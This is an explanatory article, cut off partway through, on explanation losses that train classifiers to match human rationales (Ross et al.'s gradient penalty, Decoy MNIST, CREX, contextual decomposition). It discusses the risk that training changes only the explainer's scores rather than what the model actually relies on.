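# Explanation losses: training models to match human rationales, and the risk of changing only the explanation

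## What an explanation loss is and what it assumes

An explanation loss is an extra term in the objective that a machine learning model minimises during training. Ordinary training penalises a classifier for wrong answers, and an explanation loss also penalises it when an explanation method applied to it gives high scores to parts of the input that people consider irrelevant, or low scores to parts they consider relevant. Researchers have trained neural networks this way since at least 2017, on images, text and tables, mostly to stop them from relying on accidental patterns in the training data. Researchers also call this approach explanation regularisation or explanation-guided learning.

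Explanation losses are needed because a classifier can give right answers for a bad reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual example, a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the project's systems, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, where treatment cut their risk below that of the general population. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

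The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Nobody could read a rule off the networks, but the team reasoned that the networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and chose logistic regression for use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but it has a single weight for asthma, which an analyst can set to zero or make positive. The team also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, such as deleting the asthma column, but it rejected the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women.

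Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell this case in *Right for the Right Reasons* to motivate correcting a network while it trains. (They give the predicted outcome as hospital readmission, which is the subject of the 2015 paper's other case study.) They call a model right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem.

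Asthma in the pneumonia data is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. The term still has no unified formal definition (*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, 2026). Early automatic markers of spoken English relied on the length of the answer (*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, 2026). In a popular collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, *Interpretations are Useful*, 2020). Test data from the same collection has the same pattern, so detecting a model's reliance on the patch requires an out-of-domain test, on data from a different source or distribution. Developers also can't remove the patch by deleting a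 column, as they could with asthma in a table of patients.

### Explainers, rationales and reliance

An explainer, also called an attribution method or saliency method, scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. A rationale is the set of parts that a person, or a rule written by a person, marks as the proper grounds for the label. Some researchers mark the irrelevant parts instead.

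*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) illustrates the terms with a positive film review whose typical rationale would be "great movie". Suppose the review reads "Saw it Friday, great movie" and comes from a website that happened to publish its recommendations on Fridays. Two classifiers correctly label it positive. The explainer gives its highest scores to "great" and "movie" for one classifier and to "Friday" for the other.

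Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with human rationales, so the explanation that highlights "great movie" is clearly more plausible. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the model's reliance on a feature, meaning how much the output depends on it. Testing reliance requires changing the feature. If the second classifier's confidence drops when "Tuesday" replaces "Friday", then the odd-looking explanation was faithful, and it was also useful because it exposed a shortcut. An explainer that highlighted "great movie" for that same classifier would have produced a plausible but false explanation.

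Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They object to comparisons with human annotations too, because these measure what the model *should* do. An explanation loss makes such a comparison, so a low value is direct evidence only of plausibility.

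Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody observes a network's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies. A common one is to erase the words with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. The proxies rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

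### From annotator rationales to the general objective

Human rationales entered training before deep learning did. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews and a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. One of them highlighted the passages that justified the label in 1,800 reviews, eight or nine passages in a typical review. For each passage they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, and asked the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a positive review $x$ and a copy $v$ the constraint is

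$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector and $\mu$ the required gap; the classifier can violate the constraint at a cost. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

This constraint applies to the classifier's output on two versions of a text and doesn't involve an explainer. An explainer would have made little difference, because in a linear classifier $w \cdot (x - v)$ is the summed contribution of the removed words, so a natural score for those words equals the model's reliance on them. This identity does not hold for deep networks.

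The 2007 work also indicates how much rationales vary between annotators. Of the four annotators compared, the least thorough marked about 5 passages per review and the most thorough about 11. Some passages that one annotator marked as grounds for a positive label were partly grounds for a negative label according to another.

For neural networks, researchers settled on a sum of two losses. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write it as

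$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[S\big(E(C_\theta, x),\, e\big)\big]$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $\theta$ is the set of the model's weights, which training adjusts, and $C_\theta$ is the classifier with those weights;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability;
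- $x$ is an input and $e$ its rationale, usually a string of ones and zeros with a one for each marked word or pixel;
- $E$ is the explainer, which takes the classifier and the input and returns a score for each part of the input;
- $S$ measures how far those scores are from the rationale, for example by the mean absolute difference;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples;
- $\lambda$ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much the explanation loss counts. At zero, ordinary training remains.

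If the rationale for the five words of the invented review is scaled to sum to one, as Ferreira and colleagues do for some explainers, the target is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. If the explainer's scores are 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.28, so training adds $\lambda$ times 0.28 to the loss for this review.

Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the explainer's scores, so $E$ is usually a differentiable function of the weights. $E$ also has to take little compute, because training evaluates it repeatedly. Rationales are needed only during training, and at test time the model receives just the input.

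Versions of the objective differ mainly in the choice of $E$ and in what the rationale marks. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the output with respect to parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues score groups of features, and for the skin photographs they wrote a rule that finds the coloured patches and sets their target score to zero. They caution that wrong or biased targets will produce a wrong and biased model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) still state the objective in this form in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, but they add that even an accurate outline of an object may not match the evidence a network uses to recognise it.

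### The faithfulness premise

An explanation loss acts on the explainer's scores, but its users want to change what the model relies on. They therefore have to assume that the scores reflect that reliance, and the early papers state this assumption openly. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations to match domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Rieger and colleagues introduce their objective with the words "Assuming a truthful explanation method". Resck and colleagues leave the explainer out of their loss, but they also assume a perfectly faithful one when they expect the explanations to reflect the effect of training. They concede in a footnote that no such explainer is apparent.

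No explainer in use strictly satisfies the assumption that an explanation matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation approximates that reasoning and so loses information, so the two must differ on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

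An explanation loss assumes that the explainer is accurate for the network that training produces. Finding that the explainer works well on ordinarily trained networks does not establish this, because their training did not depend on its scores. Once the scores are part of the loss, training favours weights that produce good scores, and these may include weights for which the explainer is badly wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues call it an empirical question whether optimising explanations changes a model's decision strategy as intended.

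### Two ways for the loss to fall

Training can lower the explanation loss on the Friday review in two ways. The weights may change so that "Friday" no longer affects the output, which lowers the explainer's score for the word. Or they may change so that the score falls even though the output depends on the word as much as before. This can happen, for example, if the explainer uses only one layer of the network and misses what the other layers compute. The table gives invented figures for both outcomes.

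| | Explainer's score for "Friday" | Explanation loss | Probability of "positive", original review | Probability of "positive", "Tuesday" in place of "Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Reliance changes | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Only the scores change | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The last two rows have the same explanation loss and the same classification loss on this review. Over the whole training set, the classification loss may well be lower for the bottom row, because "Friday" does predict the label there and a model that stops using it can lose accuracy. The two outcomes differ only in the last column, which neither loss includes.

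The bottom row is also worse than ordinary training for anyone who reads explanations to find faults. In the pneumonia project, the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rule about asthma. They would not have had that warning if the explainer had stopped giving asthma any weight while the network still made the dangerous mistake of lowering its risk estimate for asthmatic patients.

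Ferreira and colleagues describe the bottom row as "hacking" the explanation loss. They argue that better agreement between rationales and the guided explainer (the one used in the loss) is necessary but not sufficient for the method to have worked. They say one should also check independent explainers, which were not used in training. If the independent explainers' scores have not changed, the model has probably not changed what it relies on. These explainers can also be unfaithful, so replacing or removing the feature itself is a more direct test.

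Resck and colleagues use another name for the same outcome, saying they left the explainer out of their loss because they did not want to "train the explainer" or teach the model how to tweak it. Jacovi and Goldberg had objected in 2021, on ethical grounds, that pursuing plausibility produces explanations that convince users without being true. Resck and colleagues reply that their training changes the model's internal decision and never adjusts the explainer to please anyone.

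The phrase is handy but easy to misread. A post-hoc explainer, one that people apply to an existing model, usually has no weights of its own. It is a fixed recipe, such as "take the derivative of the output with respect to each input", and the model's weights $\theta$ enter into that recipe just as they enter into the prediction. Training the explainer therefore means lowering the explanation loss by changing what the explainer reports while the model's reliance stays the same, and the weights that change are the model's. (Some systems do have a separate module that learns to pick out rationales, but Ferreira and colleagues treat those as a different approach.)

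Words like "hack", "tweak" or "manipulate" do not imply intent here. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the two losses, and that sum has no term for how the reduction is achieved.

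## Penalising the gradient of the output with respect to the input

Ross and colleagues used the input gradient as their explainer. For a classifier that reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the input gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Each number is a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter while the others stay the same. The further a number is from zero, the more a small change to its pixel would move the output. The list can also be read as an arrow in the space of possible inputs, pointing straight across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another.

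Ross and colleagues chose the gradient partly because it is fast to compute. A common alternative in 2017 was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which alters an input many times, records the predictions and fits a simple model to them. On a laptop, explaining one image of a digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with the gradient, though these timings are meant only to give a sense of scale. At that rate, one pass with LIME over the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, would take more than a day, and training makes many passes.

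Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that a penalty keeping all of a network's input gradients small can help it generalise. The 2017 work penalised only the gradients of features that a person had marked.

### The three-part loss

The marks form a mask $A$ with one row for each training example and one column for each feature. An entry of 1 means that the feature is irrelevant for that example, so this mask is the reverse of a rationale that marks the proper grounds for the label. The full loss is

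$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}$$

where

- $n$ counts the training examples, $d$ the features and $k$ the classes;
- $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to that class;
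- $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in example $n$;
- $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights;
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, the explanation loss, takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities, keeps only the entries that the mask marks, and squares them. The third, weight decay, keeps the weights small, which makes the network's output vary more smoothly.

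The penalty can be much larger than the classification loss. Suppose a classifier has two classes and two features, and its logit (the score before conversion to a probability) is $2x_1 + 3x_2$. If $p$ is the probability of the first class, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to $x_2$ is $3(1-2p)$. At $p = 0.9$ this is −2.4, and its square is 5.76. If someone has marked $x_2$ as irrelevant and $\lambda_1$ is 1,000, this one example adds 5,760 to the loss, while its classification loss is about 0.1. Reducing the weight on $x_2$ from 3 to 0.03, with $p$ unchanged, reduces the penalty to about 0.6.

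In a linear classifier like this one, a smaller weight on a feature means the model relies on it less. But a deep network's gradient varies from input to input, and the loss evaluates it only at the training examples.

### Choices behind the penalty

A loss of this kind could enlarge the gradients of relevant features or shrink those of irrelevant ones. Ross and colleagues do the latter, for two reasons. First, even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when an example is far from the decision boundary, because a small change to the input should not alter a confident answer. Second, zero is an obvious target for an irrelevant feature's gradient, but nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

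The penalty is soft, so the network can still use the marked features if doing so lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. Deleting those features would be simpler, but if a human mask were imprecise, deletion would permanently remove good evidence. The mask has a separate row for each example because a feature can be irrelevant in one example and important in another. Unannotated examples get rows of zeros, which add nothing to the penalty, so developers can annotate as few examples as they like.

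Ross and colleagues also considered changing the irrelevant features during training and penalising any change in the prediction. They decided against it because someone would have to define sensible changes for each kind of data, which the gradient penalty doesn't require.

Developers usually choose $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data, a part of the dataset held back from training. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this procedure can favour models that exploit it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss have roughly equal magnitudes. Test accuracy was also highest at this point in their experiments, and missing the balance by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger $\lambda_1$, the classification loss becomes negligible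 and the network does no better than guessing.

Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), describes another effect of too heavy a penalty. In a small two-dimensional problem with a penalty on all gradients, training began to set the gradients to zero in some areas of the input space, usually near the edges of the training data.

The balancing rule is a rule of thumb, and it could be checked only because there was test data in which the shortcut no longer worked. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem in its digit experiment by choosing settings on validation images with misleading decoys, which a developer without such images could not do.

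### Switching between two valid rules

All the 2017 experiments used a small network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. The first dataset, Toy Color, contained artificial images of five by five pixels in four possible colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels had the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. Images of class 2 met neither condition. A network could therefore classify the images perfectly using only the corners or only the top row.

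With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. When they included annotated examples in every minibatch (the small group of examples used for one training step), 50 were enough, or 0.2%. Over a wide range of penalties and annotation counts, the network used a mixture of both rules.

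They measured the switch by counting how many of the largest gradient entries fell in the corners and how many in the top row. This is weak evidence of a change in what the network relied on, because training had penalised those same gradients and both rules still worked on the test images. On the same dataset, when they marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Changing only the reported gradients could not have produced that gain.

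The mask did not always reduce the amount of training data needed. Marking only the corners, which pushed the network towards the top-row rule, lowered accuracy until the training set passed a certain size. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

### Decoy digits and flower measurements

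The other two annotation experiments used shortcuts that failed at test time. For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4×4-pixel gray square to a randomly chosen corner of each digit image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random.

On ordinary MNIST, their network had 98% accuracy on the training images and 96% on the test images. Adding the squares raised training accuracy to 99.6% and lowered test accuracy to 55%. In one example, the network read a 7 as a 3 because of the square in the corner. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

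Each of the 100 rows in Iris-Cancer combined four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset, matched so that either set could predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random train-test splits. Removing the flower measurements from the test rows lowered average accuracy to 81%, so the network had come to depend on them. When the flower columns were marked as irrelevant during training, the network's accuracy was almost exactly the same with or without the flower measurements in the test rows.

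Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) later repeated the digit experiment with a different small network in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. Compared with ordinary training, the Ross loss raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2% and accuracy on the worst group of images from 22.4% to 85.4%.

Heo and colleagues made the task harder. Their decoy filled half the image and swapped sides with the digit at random, and at test time it indicated a wrong digit. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, and the Ross loss reached 72.5%, but only 46.2% on the worst digit. The loss still helped a lot, but the model probably still relied considerably on the decoy. When they combined the penalty with training on altered decoys, accuracy rose to 96.9%, which shows that the digits contained enough information to classify the images almost perfectly.

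### Why recovered accuracy is evidence about the model

The Decoy MNIST test shows, without using an explainer, whether training changed what the network relies on or only the explainer's scores. Accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST, so the network's predictions must have come to depend much less on the shade of the gray squares. If training had reduced the gradients at the squares but left the network as dependent on the shade as before, the random shades in the test images would still have caused errors, and accuracy would have stayed near 55%. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* likewise states that the results imply a change in why the model makes its predictions.

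The test can distinguish the two kinds of network because the shades in the test images don't follow the training formula. If they did, both kinds would score well. The test is also easier to interpret than most out-of-domain tests. Images from another hospital or camera differ from the training data in many ways, so a drop in accuracy can have many causes. Here, the training and test images differ systematically only in how the shade relates to the digit.

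Iris-Cancer provides a still more direct comparison, because the team tested the same trained network with and without the suspect features. Removing the features hardly changed the accuracy, but it may still have changed the network's output. Some probabilities might have shifted without changing the predicted class, or a few predictions might have gone from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

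A test of this kind shows that reliance changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of masks available during training. When they kept weight decay at its best setting, accuracy hardly depended on the share of examples with masks, for any of the methods that used weight decay. They suspected that weight decay had caused much of the effect reported in earlier studies.

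Their doubt applies more to their own comparison, in which the ordinary network had no weight decay, than to the 2017 results. Ross and colleagues used the same small value, $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, in all their experiments, including for the network that scored 55%. Weight decay at that setting was not enough to overcome the decoys, although the gradient penalty may have needed it to work.

The larger limit is that Ross and colleagues planted every shortcut themselves, so they knew where each one was, and none overlapped with the evidence the network was supposed to use. It is easy to mask a grey square in a corner or four columns of a table exactly, but masks for real photographs are rarely so precise. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged the masks while testing their own version of the loss, enlarged masks did the most harm because they also suppressed the gradients of relevant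 pixels. The Ross loss itself did poorly on skin photographs and coloured digits in experiments by Rieger and colleagues.

The 2017 tests also don't measure whether a model relies on shortcuts that nobody has noticed. A mask can mark only what its author knows about, and the test set breaks only the shortcut its designers had in mind. Ghitu and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that suppressing one shortcut in training may make a model rely more on others. None of the 2017 datasets had a second shortcut that could be used to test for this.

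### Finding other explanations without a mask

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows which features are misleading. They call it find-another-explanation, and it builds the masks from the networks' own gradients:

1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. Calculate its input gradients on the training set, and mark the entries that are at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one. This usually marks 2–5% of them.
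3. Train another network with these marks as the mask, so that the penalty discourages it from using the same features.
4. Repeat, adding each network's marks to the earlier ones, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The result is a series of networks that may be accurate for different reasons. An expert then inspects their explanations and chooses one.

On Toy Color, the first two networks between them used both rules. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected if no other rule existed. But the team had raised $\lambda_1$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for that network, and they caution that the heavy penalty may itself have lowered its accuracy. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later networks were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on test data without those measurements, even though the team had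 not specified which columns to avoid.

On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the accuracy of ordinary MNIST. In later rounds the gradients became more evenly spread and often followed the strokes of the digits. But by the last round, the networks had in some cases begun to use the gray squares again, even though the masks accumulate and the squares the first network relied on should still have been marked.

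Ross and colleagues do not explain the partial return, but a weakness described in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* may account for it. As the series grows, the mask can come to mark almost every feature. The penalty then applies to all features alike and no longer steers the network away from the decoy. In the simplest case, this happens after one round. Suppose one class lies in the upper right quarter of a plane and the other in the lower left. A horizontal or vertical boundary would separate them, but the first network learns a diagonal one, which depends on both coordinates. The method then marks both, and the next network has no unmarked feature left to use. The thesis avoids this by training the two networks together and penalising them when their gradients point along the same line, which produces one horizontal and one vertical boundary.

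Even when the method works, it does not show which network is right for the right reasons. The digit and flower experiments could answer that question using test data without the shortcut. A third dataset, of posts from newsgroups about atheism and Christianity, had no such test data. The words that the networks associated with each newsgroup changed from round to round and mostly looked plausible, while test accuracy was unstable.

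### Exact for small changes

Ross and colleagues claim that input gradients are "necessarily faithful to the model". In a narrow sense this is true by definition, because a gradient is a property of the function that the network computes. LIME instead fits a second model, which may approximate the first poorly.

They also had evidence from ordinarily trained networks, where they compared gradients with LIME. On newsgroup posts, the gradients identified all the words that LIME did, with similar weights. On Iris-Cancer, the gradients did better. They highlighted the flower measurements, which the fall in accuracy from 92% to 81% had already shown to matter, while LIME found only one important feature, which came from the cancer data. These comparisons do not test whether gradients still reliably show what a model relies on after training has penalised them.

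A derivative is accurate only for very small changes in the input, but relying on a feature often means responding to large ones. For example, a network may be almost certain that an image shows a 7 because of the shade of the gray square. Making the square one level brighter leaves the probability of a 7 close to 1, so the gradient of that probability is close to zero. Replacing the shade with the one that accompanied every 3 during training may still change the answer, which the near-zero gradient does not show.

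Using log probabilities in the loss reduces this problem. In two-dimensional illustrations by Ross and colleagues, the gradients of the probabilities were largest near the decision boundary, while those of the log probabilities were more even across each class's region. The loss still penalises the slope only at the training examples, and Heo and colleagues later showed that this slope can be almost zero while the output varies with the feature elsewhere. Ross and colleagues list a basic limitation in their 2017 paper. Input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, so they do not capture a feature's importance as well as some other explainers do.

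## Scoring words and groups of features against rationales

An input gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input. With text, a researcher can make a larger change by deleting a word and running the classifier again. *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) builds an explanation loss from such deletions. The method is called CREX, for "credible explanation". The paper calls a network credible when its explanations agree with what experts know, so "credibility" here means plausibility.

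### How CREX scores a word

Du and colleagues wanted an explainer that was faithful to the model, worked with any architecture, and was differentiable. They chose omission scores. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for a text $x$, the score of word $t$ is

$$s^{(t,c)} = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{\setminus t})$$

where $x^{\setminus t}$ is the text without that word. Both terms are ordinary outputs of the network, so training can adjust the weights through them in the usual way.

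Deleting a word may leave a text ungrammatical, and networks can produce odd outputs on inputs unlike their training data. To reduce this problem, Du and colleagues delete phrases of $m$ words and score each word by the average effect of deleting the $m$ phrases that contain it. In long documents, they delete and score whole sentences instead.

Suppose a model gives the invented review "Saw it Friday, great movie" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.60 without "it Friday" and to 0.40 without "Friday, great". With $m = 2$, the score for "Friday" is the average of the two drops, 0.35 and 0.55, which is 0.45. Some of that effect probably comes from "great", so deleting phrases mixes the effects of neighbouring words in their scores.

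### The terms of the CREX loss

The first term, the confident-explanation loss, penalises scores outside the rationale $r$, where $r^{(t)}$ is 1 for marked words:

$$g_{\text{conf}}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t}\big(1-r^{(t)}\big)\,\big|s^{(t,c)}\big|$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. Du and colleagues found that summing over all classes worked better than using only the correct one. The term does not directly reward high scores inside the rationale, but they expect it to produce them as a side effect.

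The second term, the uncertain-explanation loss, uses a copy $x'$ of the text with the rationale removed. One of their example reviews calls a film "so badly put together" and complains of its pacing and plot. Without those passages, little remains that could justify a negative label, so the network should become unsure. For the correct label $y$, the term is

$$g_{\text{unc}}(x') = -\big|f_y(x) - f_y(x')\big| \;-\; \alpha\cos(e, q)$$

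The first half rewards a large gap between the network's confidence with and without the rationale. It acts on the network's output, much like the constraint that Zaidan and colleagues placed on their support vector machine in 2007. Because of the absolute value, the formula would also reward a network that became more confident without the rationale, but the classification loss counters this by pushing $f_y(x)$ towards 1.

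The second half acts on explanation scores, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The list $e$ contains the sizes of the omission scores for $x'$, scaled to sum to one, and $q$ gives every word an equal share. The cosine is highest when $e$ and $q$ are proportional, so this half favours explanations in which no remaining word stands out.

Many training texts may have no rationale. For these, CREX adds up the absolute scores of all words, which favours explanations with few high-scoring words. If $N_r$ of the $N$ training texts have rationales, the full loss is

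$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{N_r}\sum_{n=1}^{N_r}\big[g_{\text{conf}}(x_n) + \beta\, g_{\text{unc}}(x'_n)\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{(N-N_r)\,C}\sum_{n=N_r+1}^{N}\sum_{c,t}\big|s_n^{(t,c)}\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss and $\beta$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The training algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the weights of the loss terms and initialise the network.
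2. Calculate the classification loss on all texts, the two rationale terms on annotated texts, and the sparsity term on the others.
3. Adjust the network to lower the total, and measure its accuracy on validation data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for about ten passes over the training data, then keep the version with the best validation accuracy.

Although three of these terms act on explanation scores, an omission score is itself a difference between two outputs. If training lowers the score of "Friday", deleting a phrase containing it from that review changes the output less. But each score measures only one deletion. If a review mentions "Friday" twice and either mention is enough to make the network confident, deleting one doesn't change the output. Both mentions then score zero, even though the prediction depends on the pair.

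### Tests on film and beer reviews

Du and colleagues trained on 1,500 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. These reviews averaged 794 words, with 125 in the rationale. Du and colleagues also trained on 4,000 beer reviews, which averaged 113 words, with 19 in the rationale. The task for the beer reviews was to judge only the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance.

On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward) and a self-attention model. They compared CREX with ordinary training and with two ways of adding training data. One added copies of the reviews translated into German and back. The other added the rationales as extra short texts, so it used the same human marks as CREX but no explainer.

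The measure of credibility was the divergence between the omission scores and the rationales, which is zero for a perfect match. CREX lowered it for all three networks on both datasets, for example from 2.86 to 2.24 for the convolutional network on film reviews. This is weak evidence that the networks changed which words they relied on, because the loss had penalised scores from the same explainer. Adding rationales as extra texts also lowered the divergence in every case, to 2.52 for the convolutional network on film reviews.

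Ordinary training, training with rationales as extra texts, and CREX all reached similar accuracy on held-out reviews from the same datasets, between 93% and just over 95%. Du and colleagues then tested the film-review networks on two collections of film reviews that they had not used for training or tuning. One has 50,000 reviews from the data-science site Kaggle, and the other, the sentence polarity dataset, has 10,662.

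| Accuracy on other film reviews (%) | Ordinary training | Rationales as extra texts | CREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, convolutional | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| Kaggle, LSTM | 73.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| Kaggle, self-attention | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| Polarity, convolutional | 60.7 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| Polarity, LSTM | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Polarity, self-attention | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 |

CREX beat ordinary training in every row, by 1.9 percentage points on average. Adding the rationales as extra texts gained 1.2 points on average, more than half as much, without an explanation loss. The figures are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Even with CREX, accuracy was far below the roughly 94% that the same networks reached on reviews from the dataset they were trained on.

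To test the beer networks, Du and colleagues removed test sentences containing words such as "taste", "smell" or "aroma", which a network that judges appearance should not need. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.1% under ordinary training and from 94.2% to 92.7% with CREX, about half as much. CREX reduced the LSTM's drop only from 3.0 to 2.5 points and left the self-attention model's drop at 3.3 points. This tests reliance more directly than the other collections do, because the reviews are otherwise the same. But the filter also removed any description of appearance in the same sentences, so the drops don't measure reliance on taste and smell alone.

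### Which parts of CREX helped

Du and colleagues also trained the convolutional network with each rationale term alone. With only the confident-explanation term, accuracy on Kaggle was 76.7%, about the same as when rationales were used as extra texts. With only the uncertain-explanation term, it was 77.6%, although the explanations agreed less well with the rationales. On the polarity data, the confident-explanation term gave the higher accuracy, 63.0% compared with 62.2%. They did not test the two halves of the uncertain-explanation term separately, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of its effect came from the half that acts on the output.

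Some of the improvement did not need rationales. With the sparsity term alone, the convolutional network gained 1.4 points on Kaggle, about a third of the full CREX gain there, and 0.7 on the polarity data. This fits the suspicion of Ghitu and colleagues that general regularisation explains part of the benefit of explanation losses.

With 500 rationales, the network did about as well as with 1,500. Missing marks did little harm, but when Du and colleagues added mistakes to 10% of the rationale data, accuracy on the other collections fell significantly. Accuracy and agreement with the rationales also became much worse when $\lambda_1$ was above 0.25, which Du and colleagues describe as overfitting to the rationales.

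CREX also made training slower, because the network has to process the text again for each deleted phrase or sentence. Training the convolutional network on film reviews took 18.1 minutes with CREX and 2.5 without it, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 24 minutes for CREX. Classifying a new review took no longer with CREX than without it.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues used an explainer that scores a whole group of features without deleting anything. Their method is CDEP, or contextual decomposition explanation penalization. The explainer, contextual decomposition, comes from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, who designed it for LSTMs. Someone first chooses a group of features, such as a phrase or a patch of an image. The method then splits the network's logits $g(x)$ into two parts:

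$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the contribution of the chosen group alone, and is unrelated to the weight $\beta$ in CREX. Everything else goes into $\gamma$, including any effect the group has only in combination with the rest of the input.

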